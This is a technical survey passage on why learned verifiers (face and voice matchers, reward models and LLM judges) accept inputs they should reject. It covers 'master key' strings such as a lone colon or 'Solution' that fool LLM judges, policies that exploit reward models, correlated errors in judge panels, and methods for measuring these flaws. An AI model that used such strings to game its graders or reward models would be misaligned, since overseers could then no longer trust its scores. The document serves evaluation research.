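In a test on synthetic data, Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar found that a matcher based on cosine similarity accepted a region with a volume close to zero, though it made more mistakes on ordinary samples than the other classifiers did. A volume that small rules out guessing with random vectors, but master faces could still pass.

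### Scoring every short response

Uniform sampling is less informative for text, because random strings of tokens are mostly gibberish that no policy would write. But for very short responses, testers can score every possible response instead of sampling. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and each model scored every token in its vocabulary as the response. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens in the models built on Gemma and about 128,000 in those built on Llama 3, including word fragments, pieces of code, emoji and blank spaces.

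This method is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token response. It also finds responses that testers would be unlikely to list. For example, one model scored "sonder", a recently coined word, higher than "Wonder".

Christian and colleagues also compared how tokens scored as answers to two questions, one asking for the best thing ever and the other for the worst. Many tokens scored badly on both, and others scored well on only one. A small group scored well on both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". These are candidates for universal inputs, but a high score isn't always a mistake. "Depends" is a defensible answer to either question, so someone still has to decide which high-scoring responses are wrong.

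The study gives rankings, not acceptance rates, because it used only a few prompts and set no threshold. To measure AR(w), testers could likewise score every token, but on many prompts, and count how often each token scores above a fixed threshold, such as the score of a typical real response. With 128,000 tokens and 1,000 prompts, this would take 128 million scores. They would have to repeat the test for each model because the rankings differ. When Christian and colleagues had the ten models rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts, the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.55.

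Scoring every possible response soon becomes impossible as responses get longer. Suppose a reward model with 128,000 tokens can score 1,000 responses a second. For a single prompt, it would take about two minutes to score all one-token responses, 190 days to score all two-token responses and 66,000 years to score all three-token responses. An exhaustive test can therefore include a lone comma but not "Let's solve this problem step by step." For longer responses, Christian and colleagues used a search guided by the model's gradients. Answers that stressed how subjective the question is scored highly both when the prompt asked for the best thing ever and when it asked for the worst.

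### Searching for the worst input

When there are too many inputs to try, testers have to search for the worst one, and the best acceptance rate they find is only a lower bound on the WAP. They can estimate how much a search missed by running it again. Li and colleagues repeated theirs on two models, changing only the random selection of questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, 269 of the 705 strings from the second run were new. For Llama-3.2-3B, 3,686 of 5,861 were new. If we treat the two runs as independent samples of all the strings the method can find, the first run found about 62% of them for Qwen2.5-7B and 37% for Llama-3.2-3B. These figures are probably too high, because both runs are likely to find the same easy strings. They also leave out any string the method cannot find. A search took only 30 to 40 minutes on one A100 processor for each pair of model and question set, so testers can repeat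 it several times.

In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue that no test can cover all the inputs that might fool a neural network. They suggest attacking a model with inputs developed on other models, at least one similar to the model under test and at least one dissimilar. They would measure similarity by centered kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 that compares how two networks represent the same inputs. Similar models probably share many of the tested model's weaknesses, and dissimilar ones may expose others. This is a reasonable way to choose a limited number of tests, but Cox and Bunzel report no experiments showing that it finds more weaknesses than other choices would.

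### From one string to many

Tests on LLM judges often report the coverage of a whole pool of K strings, also called the any-of-K rate. If each string passes for a share p of the questions, the result depends on how much the strings overlap:

- if all K strings pass for the same questions, the any-of-K rate is p;
- if they pass independently of one another, it is 1 − (1 − p)^K;
- if no two strings pass for the same question, it is K × p, up to a maximum of 1.

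With p = 10% and K = 10, the three rates are 10%, 65% and 100%. We therefore cannot tell from coverage alone how strong the individual strings are.

The table compares the first two formulas with what Li and colleagues measured for Llama-3.3-70B on MATH. In the calculated columns, every string is assumed to pass on 32.7% of the questions, the rate for the top-ranked string.

| Number of strings | Complete overlap | Measured | Independent |
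|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.7% | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| 2 | 32.7% | 44.1% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 32.7% | 55.7% | 86.2% |
| 10 | 32.7% | 61.5% | 98.1% |
| 70 | 32.7% | 71.0% | over 99.9% |

Seventy strings cover about as many questions as three independent strings would if each passed 32.7% of the time. Part of the gap exists because strings further down the list pass less often, and the rest because different strings pass on the same questions.

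A large pool of wrong responses can make a fairly reliable judge look broken. Suppose a judge accepts 0.5% of wrong responses at random. With 936 different wrong responses to each question, the any-of-K rate, which is the share of questions where the judge accepts at least one of them, would be 1 − 0.995^936, or about 99%. Real mistakes cluster on certain questions, so the true figure would be lower, but a fair comparison still needs a control with the same number of ordinary wrong answers. *AdvJudge-Zero* uses a single wrong answer per question as its baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of a pool's coverage comes from its particular strings rather than its size.

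The acceptance rate of the best single string avoids this problem, as long as testers measure it on new questions. If 936 strings each had a true rate of 2% and we tried them all on 50 questions, the luckiest would probably be accepted on five or six, an apparent rate of 10% or 12%. Li and colleagues ranked their strings on 50 questions but measured the rates in the table on 12,000, so this kind of luck can't explain the 32.7%.

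### Replacing, appending and letting a policy write

The result also depends on whether the string is the entire response given to the judge (a replacement test) or follows a wrong answer (an append test).

The result of an append test depends on the choice of wrong answers. Li and colleagues took the reference answer to a different question, put it into one of six sentence patterns such as "Final answer: …" and added a string at the end. They excluded cases where the string contained the right answer. An answer borrowed from another question is often easy to reject, since it may be a number where the question asks for a name. Wrong answers with the string added might be accepted more often if they were nearly correct, but this test does not measure that.

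In an on-policy test, testers train a policy with the judge's verdicts as rewards, instead of supplying strings themselves, and independently check which of the rewarded outputs are correct. This is the most realistic of the three tests, but it covers only what one policy writes during one training run. Li and colleagues trained a policy with half a billion parameters against Omni-Judge. The policy did not learn to write the imitation chat markers that fool this judge, and the judge rejected the wrong outputs it did write. A larger policy might still discover the markers.

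On-policy results often use a different denominator as well, counting wrong responses as a share of all accepted responses. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses, of which 100 are correct, and the judge accepts 98 of those and 18 of the 900 wrong ones. The false positive rate is 18 in 900, or 2%, but 18 of the 116 accepted responses, or 15.5%, are wrong. If the policy improves, this share will fall even if the judge stays the same.

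The independent check can also make mistakes. Li and colleagues counted an output as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it or if a number in it matched. If the reference answer is 4, a wrong solution that mentions 4 along the way can count as correct.

### What zero acceptances can support

Sometimes a verifier rejects everything in a test. If its true acceptance rate is p, it rejects n independent inputs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

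p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

Zero acceptances in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%, and zero in 200 with a rate of up to 1.5%. Master-RM accepted no appended strings on 200 questions, and Li and colleagues give an upper limit of 1.9%. Their limit is higher than 1.5% because they used the Wilson interval, which is slightly more cautious here. Supporting a false match rate of 1 in 50,000 takes about 150,000 independent trials with no matches.

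The trials have to be independent. Trying 800 strings on 50 questions gives 40,000 verdicts but only 50 independent questions. If the judge rejects everything, the upper bound is 5.8%, both for the pool's coverage and for each string's, not 3 in 40,000. Similarly, 550 people form about 151,000 pairs, but one person whose finger resembles many others appears in 549 of them.

Testing a pool of strings on more questions, however many, gives no bound for strings outside the pool. Testers can instead sample outputs from a policy to bound how often that policy writes something the judge wrongly accepts. If the judge wrongly accepts none of 10,000 sampled outputs, the rate could still be 0.03%.

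Ordinary sampling fails for much rarer events. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that an estimate from n samples is almost always zero when the true probability is far below 1/n, so it can't distinguish 10^−10 from 10^−20.

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A verifier's score provides natural levels, such as decreasing distances from a template. The method estimates how often a random input reaches the first level, then how often an input at that level also reaches the next, and so on, and multiplies the results. Nine steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each give 10^−9, and each step needs only a moderate number of samples. After each step, the method discards the inputs that fell short, copies the others and varies the copies at random while keeping them typical of the original distribution.

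*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) adapts the method to language models. Parulekar and Liu estimated how often a model would output particular tokens whose true probabilities were between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Earlier methods that search through possible texts often found no example and returned zero. Parulekar and Liu varied the model's internal activations instead of the text. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, their estimates were better than the strongest earlier method's on models with one and four layers, and about as good on a model with two. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate, which may be the safer error in a safety test.

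These models are far smaller than any LLM judge, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on one. The estimates also rely on a simplified distribution of activations, which may include some that no text produces. Shmelkin and colleagues had a similar problem when most of their ideal face embeddings did not lead to usable pictures. Even a perfect estimate of a rare event's probability is an average over some distribution of inputs, so it doesn't give the acceptance rate of the worst input.

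### What to report about a verifier

A false positive rate means little without the distribution of inputs it was measured on, such as other people's faces, random vectors, ordinary wrong answers or the outputs of a particular policy. For judges, reports should also specify whether the test strings replaced the response or were added after a wrong answer.

If testers searched for bad inputs, their report should give the search method, the number of runs, the computing time and whether the search used the verifier itself or other models, so that readers can judge how thorough the search was. The report should also give the number of strings in the pool, how often the verifier accepts the best string on new questions, and the share of questions on which the verifier accepts at least one string, with the same share for a control pool of equal size.

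A verifier that rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero, so any report of that rate must also include the true positive rate, the share of correct inputs that the verifier accepts. In their append tests, Li and colleagues measured the true positive rate by giving the judge the reference answer itself, which is about the easiest correct response to recognise. Correct solutions that a policy generates with different wording would be a harder test.

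## Why do learned verifiers accept more than they should?

Researchers have proposed at least five causes. More than one can be right, since a face matcher and an LLM judge may go wrong for different reasons. The strongest evidence comes from interventions, experiments that change a suspected cause and check whether the verifier then accepts more or less. Other evidence fits one explanation but might fit another just as well.

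### Regions without training data

Training reduces a classifier's errors on the examples it has. Where there are no examples, accepting or rejecting an input doesn't change the training loss, so the decision boundary can fall anywhere and leave much of that space on the accepting side.

One feature in the face data of Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar illustrates how much of the feature space is empty. They divided the feature's range into 100 equal bins. One user's samples fell into 35 bins, and those of ten other people fell into 50, while 24 bins contained no samples. If all 512 features were like this one, the probability that a random vector would avoid the empty bins on every feature would be 0.76^512, or about 10^−61. Almost every random vector would therefore land in a region where the verifier's decisions were never checked during training.

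If this is the cause, the accepted region should depend on how widely the training examples are spread, even when the error rates hardly change. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar tested this on 50 synthetic users with 50 features each. First they changed only the spread of one user's samples, from 0.25 to 1.75 times that of the other users. As the spread increased, the volume that this user's classifier accepted grew to nearly the whole space, although its error rates rose only slightly. Then they kept that user fixed and changed the spread of the other users' samples. When that spread was small, the classifier made almost no errors but accepted a large volume, which shrank as the spread increased. Both results held for all four types of classifier. Raising the number of users from 25 to 150 made little difference, presumably because the new users occupied much the same space as the old ones.

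They also put examples into the empty space by adding random vectors to the training data and labelling them as strangers. The random forest for faces then accepted almost no random vectors, down from 78%, while its false positive rate stayed at 3%. But the added vectors only helped in the regions they covered. The linear SVM for faces accepted 12% of random images before and 14% after. This rate fell to zero only when the training data also included the embeddings of random images.

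For classifiers trained separately for each user, these interventions establish the cause well. There is a similar comparison for LLM judges. Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B both started from Qwen2.5-7B and learned from the same 160,000 marked answers. For Master-RM-7B, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences that contained no solution, all labelled NO. None of the ten master keys was among them, yet the highest acceptance rate for any key fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Missing examples therefore explain part of the problem. They may not explain most of it, because Qwen2.5-7B accepted the average key for 12.6% of questions and Multi-sub RM for only 1.1%, without any such sentences in its training data. (The two judges also used different prompts.)

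*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compared ordinary responses with responses that earned high rewards by exploiting the reward model. In the reward model's internal representations, the exploiting responses lay much further from the centre of the ordinary ones, even after allowing for how much ordinary responses vary in each direction. We would expect this if the reward model gave unreliable scores far from its training data, but the comparison doesn't show that distance caused the high scores.

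### Confidence far from the data

Image classifiers can be very confident about inputs unlike anything they have seen, so a confidence threshold won't reliably reject those inputs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed this in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015). They searched for pictures that a classifier would label with high confidence and found many that looked to people like static or abstract patterns. The classifier gave these pictures familiar labels with over 99% confidence.

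Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved a related result in 2019 for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many pieces. Within one piece the same units are active, so the score of each label k is a linear function:

f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k.

Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards in a straight line, and from some point on it stays within a single piece. The gap between the two highest scores then grows in proportion to α. Confidence depends exponentially on such gaps, so it approaches 100%. With two labels and a gap of 0.5 × α, confidence is 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. The theorem holds for almost every starting point x, provided no two labels have the same v_k within a piece.

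The theorem shows that a plain ReLU network's confidence need not fall as inputs become stranger. It doesn't determine which label the network will choose, so it cannot show that a verifier will accept a distant input. It also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, whereas pixel values stop at 255. It doesn't cover language models, which rescale their internal vectors to a standard size.

### Crowded embeddings

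Matchers that compare embeddings by distance are different, because they reject inputs that fall in the empty space around each template. They can still have universal inputs if the templates crowd together, because a point in a crowded area is within matching distance of many people's templates.

Such a point can be far more similar to everyone in a group than they are to one another. In the earlier example, the faces had a similarity of 0.3 to one point but only 0.09 to each other. In general, if all embeddings have length 1 and their average is μ, the point in the direction of μ has an average similarity of ‖μ‖ to everyone, while two randomly chosen people have an average similarity of only ‖μ‖². If the embeddings were spread evenly over the sphere, μ would be zero and no point would have this advantage.

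The master voices that Marras and colleagues made fit this explanation, because raising a recording's average cosine similarity to many people moves its embedding towards their average. The nine cluster centres that covered most of the people in Shmelkin and colleagues' face data also fit it.

But these studies only observed crowding in finished matchers. Researchers could test its effect by training two versions of a matcher on the same photographs, with a penalty for uneven spread in only one. They would then set both to the same false match rate and search each for master faces with equal effort.

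### The part of a reward that ignores the prompt

A reward model should judge how well a response fits its prompt, but some of its score may depend on only one of the two. We can write the score for prompt x and response y as

r(x, y) = a(y) + b(x) + c(x, y).

Here a(y) depends only on the response, b(x) depends only on the prompt, and c(x, y) depends on their combination. Let c average to zero over all prompts for each response, and over all responses for each prompt, so it contains nothing that a or b could express.

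Developers usually train reward models on pairs of responses to one prompt, of which people preferred one. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that y1 beats y2 is

σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u).

The difference inside the brackets is

a(y1) − a(y2) + c(x, y1) − c(x, y2).

The term b(x), which depends only on the prompt, has cancelled. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proves more generally that adding any function of the prompt to the scores changes neither the training loss nor the ranking of responses to the same prompt. Training on pairs therefore leaves b(x) undetermined.

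The term a(y) remains, and it may be able to fit the data without c. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that a response in a training set typically appears with only one prompt. A model could therefore ignore the prompts and still learn to score each preferred response above its rival.

For a universal input, a(y) is what counts. Averaged over all prompts, the score of a fixed response is a(y) plus a constant, so the response with the highest average score is the one with the largest a(y). Now suppose that a response passes if it beats a fixed ordinary reply y0. It passes on the prompts where

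a(y) − a(y0) > c(x, y0) − c(x, y).

Suppose the right-hand side is normally distributed across prompts with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Then a response passes on 84% of prompts if its a(y) exceeds a(y0) by s, and on 98% if it exceeds a(y0) by 2s. The less a reward model uses the prompt, the smaller s is, so a universal input needs a smaller advantage.

The term b(x) has no effect on such comparisons, but it matters when a fixed threshold applies to all prompts, because a high b(x) lets nearly any response to that prompt pass. Prompts with a high b(x) resemble what biometrics calls lambs, users who are easy to impersonate, and responses with a high a(y) resemble wolves, who are good at impersonating others.

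A fixed threshold can accept a much larger share of responses on a different dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose thresholds that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a collection of rated responses. For five of six reward models, the same threshold kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but 46% to 60% of a second collection, HelpSteer2. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores on HelpSteer2, although the average human rating hardly differed between prompts.

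Some of this variation comes from a(y) rather than b(x), because responses to the same prompt have much in common. When one fixed instruction replaced every prompt, the scores still clustered by original prompt, and only the responses could have caused that. The variation also isn't all error. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score, the responses selected from HelpSteer were worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

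### How much do reward models use the prompt?

Mao and colleagues took pairs of responses that the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B had seen in training, replaced their prompts with randomly chosen ones from the same data, and scored the responses again. The difference between the two scores in a pair stayed centred on its original value, which shows that for these pairs the model's preference came mostly from a(y).

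*RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models with prompts that ask for a particular style. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of "armed robbery", and another asks for an explanation for a workshop with teenagers, so the best response to one is wrong for the other. A model that ignored the prompt would prefer the same response in both cases and be right about half the time. Three Skywork reward models averaged 65% to 70% accuracy, so they use the prompt, but not reliably.

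Other experiments change the training data. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built pairs in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." opens the preferred response 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. By our calculation, a reward model that used only this cue would have the lowest loss when σ(w) = 0.8, where w is the value of the phrase, so w = ln 4, or about 1.39. The phrase would then add 1.39 to the score of any response to any prompt. A wrong answer that opens with it would outscore a right answer without it, unless the model had also learned to add more than 1.39 for correctness.

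To make a reward model use the prompt, Mao and colleagues added copies of half the pairs in SHP, a collection of human preferences. Each copy reversed the preference and added a sentence to the prompt that justified the reversal by asking for a response as short or as long as possible. A model must use this sentence to get both versions right. With ordinary training, a one-billion-parameter model instead learned to rely mainly on the responses and favoured the ones people had originally rejected. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% without the added pairs.

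Their remedy estimates the prompt-free part of a preference during training. For two responses, it is the number g for which

average over prompts x of σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) − g) = 1/2.

Once g is subtracted, neither response has an advantage on average, and the remaining preference depends on the prompt. The method trains first on pairs where g is small or favours the wrong response, then on the rest. On the data with reversed copies, this restored accuracy to 51.6%. On a larger set of 300,000 ordinary pairs, it raised an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 72% to 82%.

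In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) strengthen c(x, y) instead. They train a decoder to reconstruct a prompt's embedding from the response, and use its error when training the reward model. The reward model should then give lower scores to responses that reveal little about their prompt. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder scored original responses above padded or flattering rewrites in 87.7% of cases, but it could not tell preferred responses from rejected ones. It therefore measures whether a response addresses the prompt, and the reward model must still judge how well. This measure can mislead for harmful requests, because a refusal looks off topic, so Lu and colleagues ignore it when it conflicts too strongly with the human preference.

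A third method penalises particular features. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reduces the information that a reward model's internal representation contains about length, flattery or formatting. Developers have to name each feature in advance, so the method would not affect a universal input that relies on another feature.

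The swapped prompts and the altered training data are good evidence that reward models learn a sizeable a(y). The inference from a sizeable a(y) to universal inputs rests on the arithmetic above. RewardBench measures accuracy on ordinary pairs, so a better score on it doesn't show that the highest a(y) has fallen. The closest observation to a universal input comes from Christian and colleagues, who found that reward models scored a few words highly as answers to both "what is the best thing ever" and "what is the worst", a result that a large a(y) would produce.

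### Judges that solve the question themselves

An LLM judge with a reference answer only has to compare the response with the reference. But it is also given the question, so it may solve the question itself and compare its own solution with the reference instead. It would then output YES whenever those two agree, whatever the response was. A response containing only a colon would pass on every question the judge can answer.

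Zhao and colleagues tested how the question affects what judges accept by removing it from the prompt, so that two judges saw only the response and the reference answer. The table shows each judge's average acceptance rate across the ten master keys.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
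| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

This intervention shows that these two judges make most of their errors in mathematics only when they see the question. In general reasoning, the larger judge improved almost as much on the multi-subject questions as it did on mathematics, but it still accepted the keys half the time on NaturalReasoning. It could not have been solving questions it didn't see, so those errors must have another cause. Zhao and colleagues report only false positives for this test, so the judges may also have rejected more correct answers without the question.

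Zhao and colleagues offer a hypothesis, based on self-solving, for why acceptance of the keys rises and falls with the size of the Qwen2.5 models. They suggest that the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, compares the texts literally and rejects anything that looks different. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters detect rough similarities in meaning but cannot check details, so they accept too much, while those with 7 and 14 billion compare carefully. The models with 32 and 72 billion, they think, can solve the questions and tend to do that instead of comparing. They sometimes saw Claude 4 Sonnet solve a question on its own, but rarely saw other judges do so.

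Their data can also test whether a judge that solves the questions accepts the keys most often on easy problems, as it should. GSM8K is the easiest of the three mathematics sets and AIME the hardest. Each cell below gives the average acceptance rate when the judge answers immediately, then the rate when it reasons in writing first and the majority of five verdicts is used.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
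|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% / 87.6% | 22.1% / 51.6% | 3.9% / 4.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 79.1% / 77.9% | 85.6% / 42.5% | 82.0% / 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% / 95.5% | 78.7% / 81.0% | 54.0% / 38.1% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 83.4% / 96.7% | 87.7% / 82.8% | 89.1% / 57.4% |

When the judges reason first, all four accept the keys less often as the problems get harder, and the larger judge in each family accepts them more often than the smaller one. Self-solving, in which the judge works out the answer itself, would produce this pattern. It would also explain why Qwen2.5-7B did so much worse on GSM8K with written reasoning, which let it solve the problems.

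When the judges answer immediately, only Qwen2.5-72B shows the pattern. LLaMA3-70B accepts the keys slightly more often on AIME than on GSM8K, and Claude 4 Sonnet, whose results prompted the hypothesis, accepts them much more often on AIME (28.2% compared with 4.7%). Even Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts depend on the response. On AIME it accepts "Solution" for 90.9% of the problems and the Japanese word for it for 12.9%, whereas a judge that used only its own solution would treat all the keys alike.

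Self-solving is therefore a good explanation for judges that reason in writing, but at best a partial one for judges that give immediate verdicts. A direct test would have each judge solve the problems without a reference answer, then check whether the keys pass mainly on the problems that judge solved correctly.

### One direction in the hidden state

The last explanation concerns the final step of an immediate verdict. Before a judge outputs its first word, it has condensed the question, the response and the reference answer into one vector h, its last hidden state. The scores for "No" and "Yes" are both linear functions of h, so F, the difference between them that Li and colleagues used in their search, is too:

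F = w · h + constant.

Only the position of h along the single direction w therefore affects the choice between the two words.

Suppose the judge rejects a wrong answer with F = 2. Replacing the answer with a short string moves h by some vector Δh and changes F by w · Δh. If this lowers F by more than 2, the verdict becomes YES. A string that lowers F by 3 on every question will pass wherever F started below 3. For a string to be universal, the shift it causes only has to be similar from question to question, much as one universal perturbation can move many pictures across a flat boundary.

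Li and colleagues examined how successful strings shifted h in three judges from different families. The shifts were mostly along a few shared directions, which pointed towards "Yes". Li and colleagues call this a description, not a causal mechanism, because they looked only at strings that had already changed the verdict. Any such string must, by definition, have moved h towards "Yes". But the shifts didn't have to share a few directions, and this part of the finding fits the explanation.

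The linear readout cannot be the whole cause, because Master-RM-7B also uses one to choose between YES and NO, and it rejects nearly all the keys. Judges differ in how far a meaningless string moves the hidden state, and the geometry does not explain that difference.

Researchers could at least test whether the shared shift is enough to change verdicts. They could compute a string's average shift on one set of questions, then add it to the hidden state on other questions where the response is an ordinary wrong answer. They would have to add it before the last layer, because a large enough shift towards "Yes" in the last layer changes the verdict by definition.

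## When does the same input pass several separately trained verifiers?

One defense against a string that fools a judge is to add two more judges and accept an answer only when all three accept it. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make their mistakes on the same inputs.

### What a panel buys

Suppose each of k verifiers accepts a wrong input with probability p. If their errors are independent, all of them accept it with probability p^k. If they share one flaw, they accept the same inputs and the probability stays at p. A simple model covers the cases in between: on a share c of inputs the verifiers all give one common verdict, and on the rest they decide independently. Then

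P(all accept) = c × p + (1 − c) × p^k.

In this model, c is also the correlation between the errors of any two verifiers. With three verifiers and a majority vote, p^k is replaced by 3p²(1 − p) + p³. For p = 10% the two rules give these rates of wrong acceptance:

| Correlation | All three must accept | Two of three must accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 0.2 | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
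| 1 | 10% | 10% |

A correlation of 0.2 between the verifiers' errors makes a wrong unanimous verdict about 21 times as likely as independent errors would, but a wrong majority only 1.5 times as likely. Requiring unanimity also rejects more correct answers. If each verifier independently rejects 5% of them, the unanimous rule rejects 14.3% and the majority rule 0.7%.

However, the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all three verifiers, or a majority of them, accept the same wrong input. At a correlation of 0.2, any two of the verifiers both accept 2.8% of wrong inputs. If these are the same inputs for every pair, that 2.8% pass all three verifiers, and no others pass a majority. If they are different inputs for each pair, no wrong input passes all three, but 8.4% pass a majority. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found this problem with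 LLM judges. Concentrating errors in a small group of judges could lower the measured correlation even as majority decisions became less reliable.

All these rates are averages over ordinary inputs. Like the average for a single verifier, they can miss a rare string that every member accepts. Anyone who finds such a string can use it to pass every time.

If a panel of verifiers must agree unanimously, it accepts a fixed input no more often than its strictest member does. LLaMA3-70B accepted a lone colon as the answer to most multi-subject questions, but GPT-4o accepted it for only 4.7%, so requiring both to accept would let it pass for at most 4.7%. A majority vote gives no such guarantee, because two lenient judges can outvote a strict one.

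### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Even unrelated models would agree more often than chance, because a plausible wrong option will attract most of them, but that doesn't explain why some pairs agree so much more than others. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

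On the larger leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On the smaller leaderboard, agreement was only 2.2 points higher for models from the same company. Accuracy mattered more there. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often.

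Accurate models also agree because they are both right, which a measure of shared mistakes has to exclude. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. If both models are right on 80% of questions with four options, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is about 0.42. (The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.) Among 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty is probably not the main reason.

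A judge is likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing a reference answer. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after allowing for their accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

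### How many independent votes does a panel contain?

The average of k votes with correlation ρ is as variable as the average of

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4 no number of judges provides more than 2.5 independent votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and on 29 of those they chose the same wrong label. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on only about 0.04 items, given their individual error rates.

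Some of these errors may be defensible, because the "right" label was the majority choice of 100 people and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. But the panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the roughly 94% predicted by a simulation in which the same judges voted independently. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation.

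Hossain and colleagues tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Using different providers hardly helped, since the average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models.

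Mixing strong and weak judges did add independence. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one averaged 0.07, and adding five open models to six frontier ones raised n from 1.9 to 3.8. But a weak judge's errors can be independent and still too numerous for it to be useful. The majority vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 scored 93.3% on their own.

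These studies measured errors on ordinary questions, so they are only indirect evidence about universal inputs. Judges can fail together because a question is hard, even if no single string fools them all. A string could also fool them all even if they don't fail together on ordinary questions, since judges with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary answers accept master keys at very different rates.

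### Ensembles of reward models

Developers have tried using panels of reward models, hoping that several would be harder for a policy to exploit than one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality.

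Scoring each response by the ensemble's lowest score, or penalizing disagreement within the ensemble, kept true quality from falling when the best response was picked from larger and larger sets, up to 12,500. Using the plain average did not prevent the fall when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced the decline but stopped it only when training also included a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. With a single reward model, stopping the decline required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

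Both cautious rules rely on at least one member not overrating the response. If all five overrate it equally, the lowest score is as wrong as the average and the penalty for disagreement is zero. The five models in this experiment started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, so they could easily share flaws. The test could also miss a flaw that the large reward model shared with the five.

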